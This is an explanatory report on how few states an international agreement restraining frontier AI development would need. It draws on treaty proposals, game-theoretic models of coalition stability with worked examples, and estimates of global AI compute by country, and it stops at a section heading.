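# How few participants an effective frontier AI restraint regime would need

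## What does it mean for a restraint regime to have enough participants?

A frontier AI restraint regime is an international agreement, with its checks and penalties, that halts or limits the development of the most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no such regime exists. Several groups have proposed one, but they differ widely on membership. One proposal would have to reach every country, while according to a sympathetic account of another, the United States and China could manage largely on their own.

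"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by having computers repeatedly adjust billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well on enormous amounts of data. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and no one can yet confidently work it out by inspecting the weights.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on course to learn how to control superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks) before they build it, and that human extinction could follow. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Other people want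 a slowdown for more familiar reasons, such as new weapons, mass unemployment, or a single company or government gaining power that nobody can check.

In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The executives agree less on what they want. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, joint testing of models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself,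 and a full pause. Only the last two would restrain development itself. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same reporters that the coordination a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

### Chips, training runs and what a regime would forbid

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the *Summary* of the Scher draft, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Training at that scale takes a building full of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip also used as the standard unit of computing capacity, performs around 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Even at peak speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years for a run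 of 10^25 FLOP. Three thousand of them, working at 40% of peak, would finish in roughly three months.

Restraint is enforceable only because frontier AI needs so many chips. Software can be copied for free, but Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that large numbers of chips are detectable, easy to count, and made through a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

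Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full capacity would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the hardware limit helps enforce the training limit. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is looser. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly raise a shared ceiling on capability through the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts.

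### Three numbers under one question

A party to the regime, or participant, is a state that accepts its obligations. A holdout is a state that stays out even though the parties have invited it to join. Leakage is the movement of restricted development, or of inputs such as chips and researchers, from parties to non-parties. A minilateral regime includes only the few states that matter most for a problem, while a universal regime is open to all states and aims to include nearly all of them.

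"How many participants does it need?" can mean at least three things: how many states have to negotiate the deal, how many have to join before it binds anyone (which treaty lawyers call the entry-into-force threshold), or how many have to comply, willingly or otherwise, for it to hold. People who disagree about the size of a regime are often answering different versions of this question.

In the Scher draft, the United States and China negotiate the agreement and alone make up the initial Executive Council that governs it. Other states join later, so two members are enough to start. But Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries". The parties would have to get the remaining countries to comply through persuasion and shared benefits, then through export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort through cyber or military attacks on the offending facilities.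 Export controls can make a country comply without its agreement by preventing it from buying the chips.

Plan A also begins with the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). An Astral Codex Ten post says including the other countries "isn't strictly necessary", since none of them can do much with AI. This conflicts with Scher and colleagues less than it seems to, because the post assumes that the chip factories are in the United States, China, or client states that do as they are told. The plan therefore relies on Taiwan complying even if it doesn't sign. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous the next most capable countries are, and how soon.

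*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a larger founding group of NATO's members plus China, with some states that are weaker but not negligible AI developers still outside. Finke expects the signatories to press those states to join. A deal negotiated by two states may therefore need more states to comply than one negotiated by more than thirty, depending on how long each deal has to last.

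### Effectiveness is delay

A restraint regime stops protecting anyone once an actor it does not bind reaches the capability it forbids, so the natural measure of how well it works is how long that takes. An outside actor's catch-up time is the time it needs to reach the point where the parties stopped. The regime can last no longer than the shortest catch-up time among all outsiders, whatever the average catch-up time or the number of signatories.

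Catch-up time differs from how far behind a country looks today. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates it from the capability gap, which is a distance, and from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. In his model a follower advances in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed amount of ground each month, and copying from the leader closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. Once the leader halts, there is less and less to copy, and the follower slows down. With a gap G, own research at speed a, and a monthly copying share δ, the catch-up time is

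T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to copying, so it needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements of any country. They suggest that a list of the best foreign models is a poor guide to which holdout matters most, because a country that relies on imitation has nothing new to copy once the leader stops, while one with its own chips and research can keep advancing.

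An example with invented numbers shows how the delay a regime achieves depends on who joins. Suppose state A leads and is about to cross the forbidden line. If A stopped there, B would need one year to reach the line, C three years and D twelve, and anyone else would need at least thirty.

| States that comply | First to arrive from outside | Length of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 year |
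| A and B | C | 3 years |
| A, B and C | D | 12 years |
| A, B, C and D | some other state | 30 years |
| A, C and D | B | 1 year |
| B, C and D | A | none |

Adding B to A extends the regime by two years, adding C extends it by nine more, and adding D by another eighteen. But how many years a state adds depends on which others have already joined. If C and D join A while B stays out, they add nothing, and the regime of three is shorter than the regime of A and B. B adds two years to a regime that contains only A, and twenty-nine to one that already contains A, C and D.

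The regime would also change real catch-up times. If A and B halt and some of their engineers and chips end up in C, C might catch up in two years instead of three, even though no member has left the regime. If A and B control the chips that C needs and refuse to sell them, C might take six years, even though it hasn't joined.

A state that joins may still cheat, so joining does not permanently take it off the list either. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a party that secretly restarts after one year needs 8.6 months to reach the frozen frontier, and one that restarts after two years needs only 5.7 months. Joining still delays a follower's arrival. A follower that never joined would reach the frontier at month 12, while one that complied for two years before restarting would reach it at about month 30, and the other members might detect the violation before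 then.

Catch-up time is an upper limit, because the parties may not wait for an outsider to catch up. Finke imagines a non-signatory that gets enough chips and starts building a data centre. He recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice so that they can stay ahead of it, partly because four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier facility. MIRI's draft sets a notice period of twelve months, during which the other parties could act to stop the departing state from keeping the means to build superintelligence. Short notice protects the parties against holdouts, but it also lets any party become a holdout within four months.

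Even a regime that every state had joined could last only a limited time, because a hidden project inside a member state would also be unbound by it. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme running on the other 1.5% would need upwards of a decade to become decisive. If that is roughly right, recruiting a country that would need twenty years to catch up adds little to how long the regime could last until inspectors get better at finding chips.

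### How long is long enough?

How many states are enough therefore depends on what the time gained is for. In the invented example, a government that wants one year needs only A to take part. Barnett and Scher argue similarly that if the American lead is large enough, the United States could pause alone for a short while, use the time to negotiate, and show through the sacrifice that it takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, China has to take part from the start.

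A decade-long delay requires more members (A, B and C in the example). Plan A aims for roughly this and would put off superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, described in Axios' *First look* (2026) spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" under a deal between all the major world powers. Kokotajlo is not sure that ten years would be enough to solve alignment, and Plan A allows a longer pause if it is not.

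An open-ended ban is much harder to sustain with few participants. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years and less than one in ten years. By then the possible holdouts would include university departments and private households, so the number of participating states would no longer show whether the regime had enough participants. The extrapolation is probably too steep, because some of that progress comes from experiments on the clusters a regime would shut down. Barnett and Scher list the size of that share as an open question. Still, the expected fall in computing needs is why their institute's draft restricts research as well as chips and seeks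 to include every country. The AI Futures Project also has a stricter option, Plan S, which a commenter on its announcement described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Kokotajlo replied that it might even be better than Plan A.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". This is the closest thing so far to the start of a restraint regime, though a dialogue limits nothing by itself. Governments that wanted to go further could choose among five kinds of membership. One country could restrain itself and hope to use its lead. The United States and China could make a pact. A chip club could form among the countries that together hold the chokepoints of advanced chip production, which are stages controlled by so few firms or states that they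 can deny access to everyone else. Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI industry, could start a coalition and try to get the leading AI countries to join. Or governments could hold out for a treaty that nearly every state joins.

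## What does the theory of collective action say about small agreements?

When some states hold back from building dangerous AI, the other states become safer too, whether or not they hold back themselves. Economists call a benefit that reaches everybody a public good. A state that kept developing AI while benefiting from others' restraint would be free riding. No world government can make a state sign a treaty, so the theory of collective action is about how much cooperation survives when any state may free ride. Economists have studied this mainly for environmental treaties, and their best-known finding is that agreements that require a lot of their members stay small.

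The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing public goods. In a small group, each member gets a large share of the benefit, and the others notice if one stops contributing.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) considered situations in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. He defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members are better off cooperating than if nobody cooperated, even when everyone outside the group free rides. The members may resent the free riders, who do better still.

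Whether newcomers raise k depends on the problem. If some shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, they need no more contributors when other ships start to use its light. But if a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels operate at once, newcomers can raise the number of participants needed. If 90 out of 100 owners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their vessels and 10 others operate at any one time, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, all 120 have to take part. Restraint on AI is more like the harbour if every new company or country that can build frontier systems adds to the danger.

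### Ten states, three members

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simple model to examine which agreements would last without anyone to enforce them. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains itself gives up 5 units of benefit, and its restraint provides 2 units to every state, including itself.

| Members of the agreement | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
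|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Schelling's k is three here, because three members gain by restraining themselves and two would lose. In Barrett's model, the agreement also stops growing at three. If one of the three members left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop restraining themselves too. The leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0, so it stays. A fourth state would not join, because it already gains 6 from the three members' restraint, and joining would bring it another 2 at a cost of 5, leaving it with 3. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost to a state of restraining itself divided by the benefit its restraint gives each state.

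Economists call an agreement like this self-enforcing: no member gains by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

The three-member agreement produces a total gain of 45, out of a possible 150. Each state would much rather be one of the seven outsiders. Barrett shows that if the states must decide publicly and in turn, the early ones all stay out and leave the last few to sign. In this example, the first seven would refuse.

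The ten states could try to solve this problem by writing a treaty that binds nobody until all of them have ratified it. Suppose nine ratify and the tenth refuses. The nine can abandon the treaty and get nothing, or rewrite it to go ahead without the tenth and gain 13 each. The tenth state can predict that they will go ahead, so the requirement that all ten ratify doesn't deter it from refusing. Barrett's model depends heavily on this assumption that parties can always renegotiate. Without it, patient states could sustain an agreement of any size by threatening to end cooperation permanently if anyone defected.

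The threat would be believable if each state gave up 19 by restraining itself, instead of 5. Nine members would then lose 1 each by continuing without the tenth, so they would stop, and all ten would stay in. But full cooperation would be worth only 1 to each state, instead of 15. Large agreements hold in this model only when there is little to gain from them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached a similarly gloomy conclusion about resources that many countries share. But full cooperation between two states is always sustainable in the 1998 model, which is some encouragement for a pact between the United States and China.

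### How firm is the small number?

States in the example either restrain themselves or don't, but a real treaty can also set how much each member does. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models countries that choose how far to cut their emissions. The benefit to the others rises in proportion to the cut, and the cost rises with its square. Coalition members choose the cuts that are best for the coalition as a whole, so each new member makes all of them cut more deeply. A country that leaves escapes its own cost, but the remaining members then cut slightly less. In suitable units, a member of a coalition of three gets 2 whether it stays or leaves, while a member of a coalition of four gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. In this model, no coalition of more than three is stable, however large the benefits or costs.

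*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) models a coalition that moves first and outsiders that respond. With quadratic benefits and costs and more than four countries, it finds a single stable agreement, which has two, three or four members. Members' welfare at that size is almost the lowest it could be at any size.

These limits depend on an assumption about costs. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, found that nearly everyone in this literature had assumed that the cost of each further unit of effort rises at a constant or increasing rate. If that rise slows at some point, as it can when a country has several technologies to choose from, a stable coalition can be of any size.

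The standard models also assume that a state thinking of leaving expects the others to carry on without it. Grabisch and colleagues describe models in which states look further ahead. In the ten-state example, an agreement of six can then hold. Each of the six gains 7. If one left, the other five would gain only 5 each, and more would leave until three remained. The first to leave would end up with 6 instead of 7, so it stays. An agreement of nine holds for the same reason. Three separate pacts of three states each would also hold, because each pact would collapse if it lost a member. Schelling had noticed that states left out of a first coalition may find it worthwhile to form a second.

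Treaties often have far more members than the standard theory predicts. Harstad notes that the Paris climate agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country in the world. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed one explanation, that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Barrett (1999) makes the related point in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty can have full membership and still suffer from free riding if every party does too little.

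Laboratory evidence is mixed. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports an experiment in which, as the theory predicts, few players joined when the rules made members act fully in their common interest. But Burger and Kolstad (2009) found in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* that coalitions grew when the public good became more valuable, which contradicts one of the theory's central results. The prediction that a coalition will be small is probably more reliable than any prediction of its exact size.

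### What a penalty changes

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), Barrett argues that a treaty has to change countries' incentives so that joining and complying are in each one's interest. The ten-state example shows how large the change has to be. Joining always takes 5 from a state's payoff and adds 2, a net loss of 3. If members impose a penalty of more than 3 on each outsider, every outsider does better by joining. Once all ten are in, a state that left would get 18 minus the penalty, which is less than the 15 it gets by staying.

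In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed an arrangement of this kind, called a climate club. *Earth stewardship* summarises the idea as members giving one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get. In Nordhaus's simulations, no coalition that cut emissions substantially was stable without penalties, but a small tariff on imports from non-members kept a large one stable.

A club may have to reach a certain size before its penalties work. Suppose a state loses 3 by joining, and each member can impose a loss of 0.5 on an outsider. Six members can impose a loss of 3, which only matches the loss from joining, but seven can impose 3.5. A club of seven would therefore draw in the rest, while a club of three would not grow. But if one state could impose a loss of 4 on an outsider by withholding something valuable, that state's membership would matter more than the number of other members.

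Penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them. With nine members and one holdout, each member would gain 2 if the holdout joined. If each member loses more than 2 a year from the penalty, the holdout can expect them to lift it eventually. In his 1999 article, Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade measures were believable largely because its parties worried about leakage. They expected production of the banned chemicals to move to outsiders, so they had their own reasons to restrict that trade. Something similar could apply to AI chips. Refusing to sell them to a holdout costs the seller money, but it also lengthens the time the holdout needs to catch up, which the parties want anyway.

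A charge for leaving can also help, since Grabisch and colleagues found that it can make larger coalitions stable. The twelve-month notice period in MIRI's draft could work the same way if the other parties used it to make leaving less attractive.

Barrett adds that a penalty big enough to stop a member from leaving would also stop it from cheating, since the worst it can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left. But his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A hidden AI project would escape the penalty until someone found it.

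### When one developer can undo everyone's restraint

In the ten-state example, three restrained states produce three tenths of the benefit that ten would. The benefit of restraint might not be proportional in the case of superintelligence. If a single unrestrained developer can build it, and it kills people everywhere, the other developers' restraint will have achieved nothing.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem in 1983. He imagined an island on which each inhabitant builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The flood comes in over the lowest wall, so the height of the others doesn't matter. A regime facing a problem like this needs every actor capable of doing what it prohibits, and nobody else. If four countries could build superintelligence, the regime needs all four, and a treaty signed by three of them and the other 190 countries would not protect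 anyone.

The temptation to free ride also disappears. Suppose all ten states are capable. Restraint still costs each of them 5, and each gets 20 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing otherwise. Full cooperation is worth 15 to each, as before, but a state that leaves now drops from 15 to 0, whereas in the earlier game it rose from 15 to 18. A treaty that binds nobody until all ten have ratified it didn't work before, but it works here because the tenth state knows that the other nine have nothing to gain by going ahead without it.

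Trust is a harder problem, because a state that restrains itself while another doesn't loses 5. It will therefore restrain itself only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that all the others will too. If it judges each of the other nine separately, and their choices are independent, it has to be about 86% sure of each one. With only two other capable states, being 50% sure of each would be enough. Small numbers therefore still help, though for a different reason from Olson's.

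A state that doubts the danger is a bigger problem. Suppose it sees only a 20% chance that the others are right about superintelligence. Full cooperation then brings it a benefit of 4 (20% of 20) but requires it to give up 5, so it refuses even if all nine of the others have joined. It refuses because it thinks the danger probably isn't real, not because it hopes to free ride on their restraint. Experts disagree about AI by at least this much. In the survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction below 10%.

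The others could pay the doubter to join. In the example, the doubter needs slightly more than 1, and the other nine stand to gain 15 each. But every capable state is in the same position, and one that fully believes in the danger could pretend to doubt it to get paid. Large enough penalties would also work, though Barrett thinks it unfair to punish countries that have no interest in the good a treaty provides, as opposed to those that free ride on it. He recommends also compensating the uninterested countries, as the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries.

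### Delay falls between the two games

A regime that leaves out a capable state can still delay that state or reduce the number of dangerous projects in the world. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. With five projects, it would be about 23%. Any remaining project could still cause a disaster, but stopping half of them would be well worth doing. Because stopping only some projects would help, each state would be tempted to leave the stopping to others, as in the first game.

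When the benefit depends on catch-up times, it matters which states join as well as how many. In the invented example from the previous section, A leads, B would need one year to reach the forbidden line, C three, D twelve and everyone else at least thirty. Suppose each year of delay is worth 1 to every state, and complying costs a state 4 however long the regime lasts. (In reality, a longer halt would cost more.) If A complies alone, it gains one year of delay, for a net loss of 3. If A and B comply, they get three years and each loses 1. If C joins them, they get twelve years and each gains 8. The smallest worthwhile coalition again has three members, but here they must be A, B and C.

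D has good reason to join them. If it stays out, it gets twelve years of delay at no cost, and if it joins, it gets thirty at a cost of 4. Free riding reappears among states further from the frontier. Suppose the next state, E, would arrive in year 30 and another, F, in year 32. Joining would give E two more years of delay at a cost of 4, so it stays out. A state is tempted to free ride when another outsider is close behind it, because its own restraint then adds little delay. If many countries are about equally far from the frontier, none of them gains much by joining unless the rest join too.

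The number of states the regime needs also depends on how long safety research takes. Suppose a delay is worth nothing unless it lasts until researchers can make superintelligence safe. The regime then needs every state that could build superintelligence before that work is done. If the work takes ten years, those states are A, B and C, which are playing the weakest-link game, and the regime can do without D. If it takes twenty years, the regime needs D as well.

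### Starting small and growing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a second article, in 1998, that cooperation will often go deeper if a treaty begins with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later. Suppose three states would accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs and seven others would accept only 10^26. If all ten negotiate together and each has a veto, the limit will be 10^26. If the three begin alone, they can set it at 10^24 without facing a veto from the other seven, who can join when they are ready to accept that limit.

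This works best when a partial agreement is useful in the meantime. If one of the seven could build superintelligence, a strict limit that it rejects may protect people less than a looser one that it accepts. Barrett also finds that in the first game, states that decide early stay out, so the founders may wait a long time for others to join. Deciding in turn doesn't cause this problem in the weakest-link game, provided that every state believes in the danger. The last state to decide will join if it sees that the other nine have, and the earlier states can work this out in advance.

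Founders may also write terms that suit themselves. If the United States and China agreed to freeze AI development where it stands, they would keep their lead while asking India or France to give up trying to catch up. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models agreements that merge step by step into larger ones, such as national carbon markets that link up. Signatories divide the gains from each merger, measured against the situation just before they sign. Heitzig proves that an agreement which includes everyone will last once it exists. But it may never form, because every state has to sign. States that currently hold the advantage can veto a global agreement based on today's situation, and which states hold it can keep changing.

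In one example with four players, two pairs keep forming and breaking up in turn without ever signing the global agreement, although each player would prefer some version of it. Heitzig found this cycle under an earlier, weaker definition of a worthwhile move, and it is not known whether a similar cycle can happen under his current definition. The players are certain to reach the global agreement if there are three of them, or if every player prefers every version of it to every smaller arrangement. The model allows unlimited side payments, which makes agreement easier than it would be in practice.

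Founders can limit how long their terms last. In a model that Harstad describes, a coalition that is still missing members prefers a short agreement to a long one, so that it can renegotiate when they arrive. Short agreements are inefficient because countries put off investments that would weaken their position in the next round of talks. Staying out is therefore less attractive, since a state knows the others would respond with a short agreement, and the coalition can grow beyond three members.

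## Who could build frontier AI outside an agreement, and how fast is that list growing?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's computing power for AI has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

Epoch worked out countries' shares of AI compute in October 2026 from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. The American share is rising and reached 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). If China still took about 10%, the rest of the world got 12%, though that could be more chips than before because the total is growing fast.

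### Why other sources say 90%

Other sources put the two countries' share at about 90%. That figure comes from an earlier count of large chip clusters, in which Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. The count includes only clusters that Epoch could identify, so it probably misses many smaller sites in other countries. It also misses some in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

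Counting compute by owner rather than location gives a different answer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that companies may build data centres abroad, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia would count as American by owner and Malaysian by location.

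Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Anthropic, for example, uses the Colossus 1 data centre, which belongs to SpaceXAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that customers can use many AI supercomputers through cloud services.

China's share also depends on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China at 11% of the world total in gigawatts of power and about 5% in H100-equivalents. The two figures differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. This is a rough measure, because real performance can differ from the specifications.

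For a restraint regime, location and ownership both matter. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. They argue that neither connection by itself gives a government control. If the United States joined a regime, it could order American companies to stop frontier training at their foreign sites too. A host government that tried to take over such a site would have to run it without the owner's help. So part of the 18% outside the two leading countries would be hard for a holdout to use.

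### How many chips a training run needs

If a developer gets 40% of an H100's peak speed in practice, then in 100 days one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore takes about 290 H100s. A run of 10^26 takes about 29,000, and one of 10^27 about 290,000. A developer willing to train for a full year could complete 10^27 FLOP with about 79,000. Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, as major labs now do according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, could roughly halve that number.

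The largest single data centre had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. A single site could therefore first complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days in mid-2025. The largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach about 1.8 million H100s by December 2026. 10^27 FLOP is a fairly low estimate of what a holdout would have to match, since the leading companies could now use several times more compute.

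The world as a whole has far more than this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. If that total is for the end of 2025, the same growth would have brought it to about 31 million by mid-2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (2026) reported that just over 60 giant data centres, finished or under construction in July 2026, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a higher total of about 44 million, but the figure is unreliable because it mixes finished and unfinished sites.

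Even 18% of the older total is about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for ten simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP. Europe, with about 5% of the world's compute, would have around 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly three such runs. According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, the European Union came third in Epoch's 2025 ranking, behind the United States and China, with Norway fourth and Japan fifth.

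### Why the totals overstate the threat

A frontier training run needs its chips in one place, or in a few places with fast connections, and third countries' chips are scattered. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), uses Epoch's cluster data to compare countries as of October 2025. The data included 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined. Those 79,000 would be just enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year if they ran as a single machine. Germany's Jupiter, one of the largest public systems in Europe, has 24,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100, and would need more than three years to do the same.

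Most chips are also already being used to answer users' questions, rank search results and train smaller models. Epoch AI finds that even worldwide, a lot of AI compute is not used by the top frontier labs. A government could redirect chips to a national project, but it would have to take them from paying customers, many of them foreign.

Abecassis and colleagues stress that a frontier programme needs several training runs per generation, not just the final one, and many experiments, some of which fail. It also needs expert-labelled data, which developers usually produce privately at great cost, and enough leading researchers. They think Meta, which had plenty of chips and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few of those researchers. If that is right, a Gulf state with 300,000 chips and no experienced team might not be close to frontier AI.

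The record of actual training supports this. By one count in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), American developers produced 104 notable language models in 2025, Chinese developers 62, South Korean developers nine, and European and British developers eight combined. The United States and China therefore made about 91% of these models, but they account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*. Other countries produce capable models with much smaller training runs.

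### Who is next in line?

The French company Mistral is probably the best-known frontier-oriented developer outside the United States and China. The Next Web reported that it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026. Abecassis and colleagues had described Mistral's earlier work as somewhat below the frontier but comparable to it, at lower cost. They write that open-weight models trail the best closed models by more than six months overall, and by about three months in certain capabilities. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, Mistral's lag may be longer.

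If an agreement froze the frontier, Mistral might take longer than its current lag to catch up, because it would have nothing new to copy. It would need more chips and more research of its own to go past that frontier alone.

Several countries plan to have the chips, and Europe 2031 lists data centre announcements in six of them. It also estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026. Dividing the AI Index's total of H100-equivalents by that figure gives about 570,000 per gigawatt, so a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about half a gigawatt.

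| Country | Announced capacity | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 2.9 million |
| India | 5 GW | 2.9 million |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 2.3 million |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 2.1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 2.0 million |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 1.4 million |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the finished sites would provide more computing power than the table suggests. But companies may never build some of them, and foreign companies may own or rent many of the rest. Developers also plan sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

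In Europe 2031's default forecast, Europe's share of world compute is slightly above 5% in 2031, about the same as now. But its capacity grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21, with more than a third of it in France. That capacity would be enough for about 40 simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP. A country with a small share of the world's compute can still acquire enough to build frontier AI outside an agreement, because doing so takes a certain amount of compute rather than a share of the world's total.

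### Pooling what no single country has

A group of middle powers might reach the frontier sooner by combining their resources. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but too little to sustain frontier development alone, build frontier models together. They want these countries to avoid depending on American or Chinese systems and the project to put safety and reliability first. Still, if the leading countries agreed to stop, such a partnership could become the most advanced developer outside the regime.

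The proposal relies partly on infrastructure the European Union has already planned. Five "Gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027, or over 500,000 in total. In principle, that is enough for a 10^27 run with ample capacity left for experiments. The memo also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers born elsewhere who now work in California, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to move.

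Money is a harder problem. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to its AI facilities, roughly enough to pay for one cluster of that size. The projections may be low, since Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The memo itself says that bridge powers can't match American or Chinese spending in the short term and should bet on different technical approaches.

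The plan also assumes that its members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Its prospects under a restraint regime would therefore depend on whether the parties to that regime kept selling those chips.

Pooling resources changes which states a regime needs. Suppose France, Germany, Japan and Canada would each need ten years to reach the forbidden capability alone, but only three years together. A regime meant to last five years would have to stop the partnership, though it might not need all four countries to join. If the two with the most chips joined, the other two might again need about ten years.

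### The requirement falls every year

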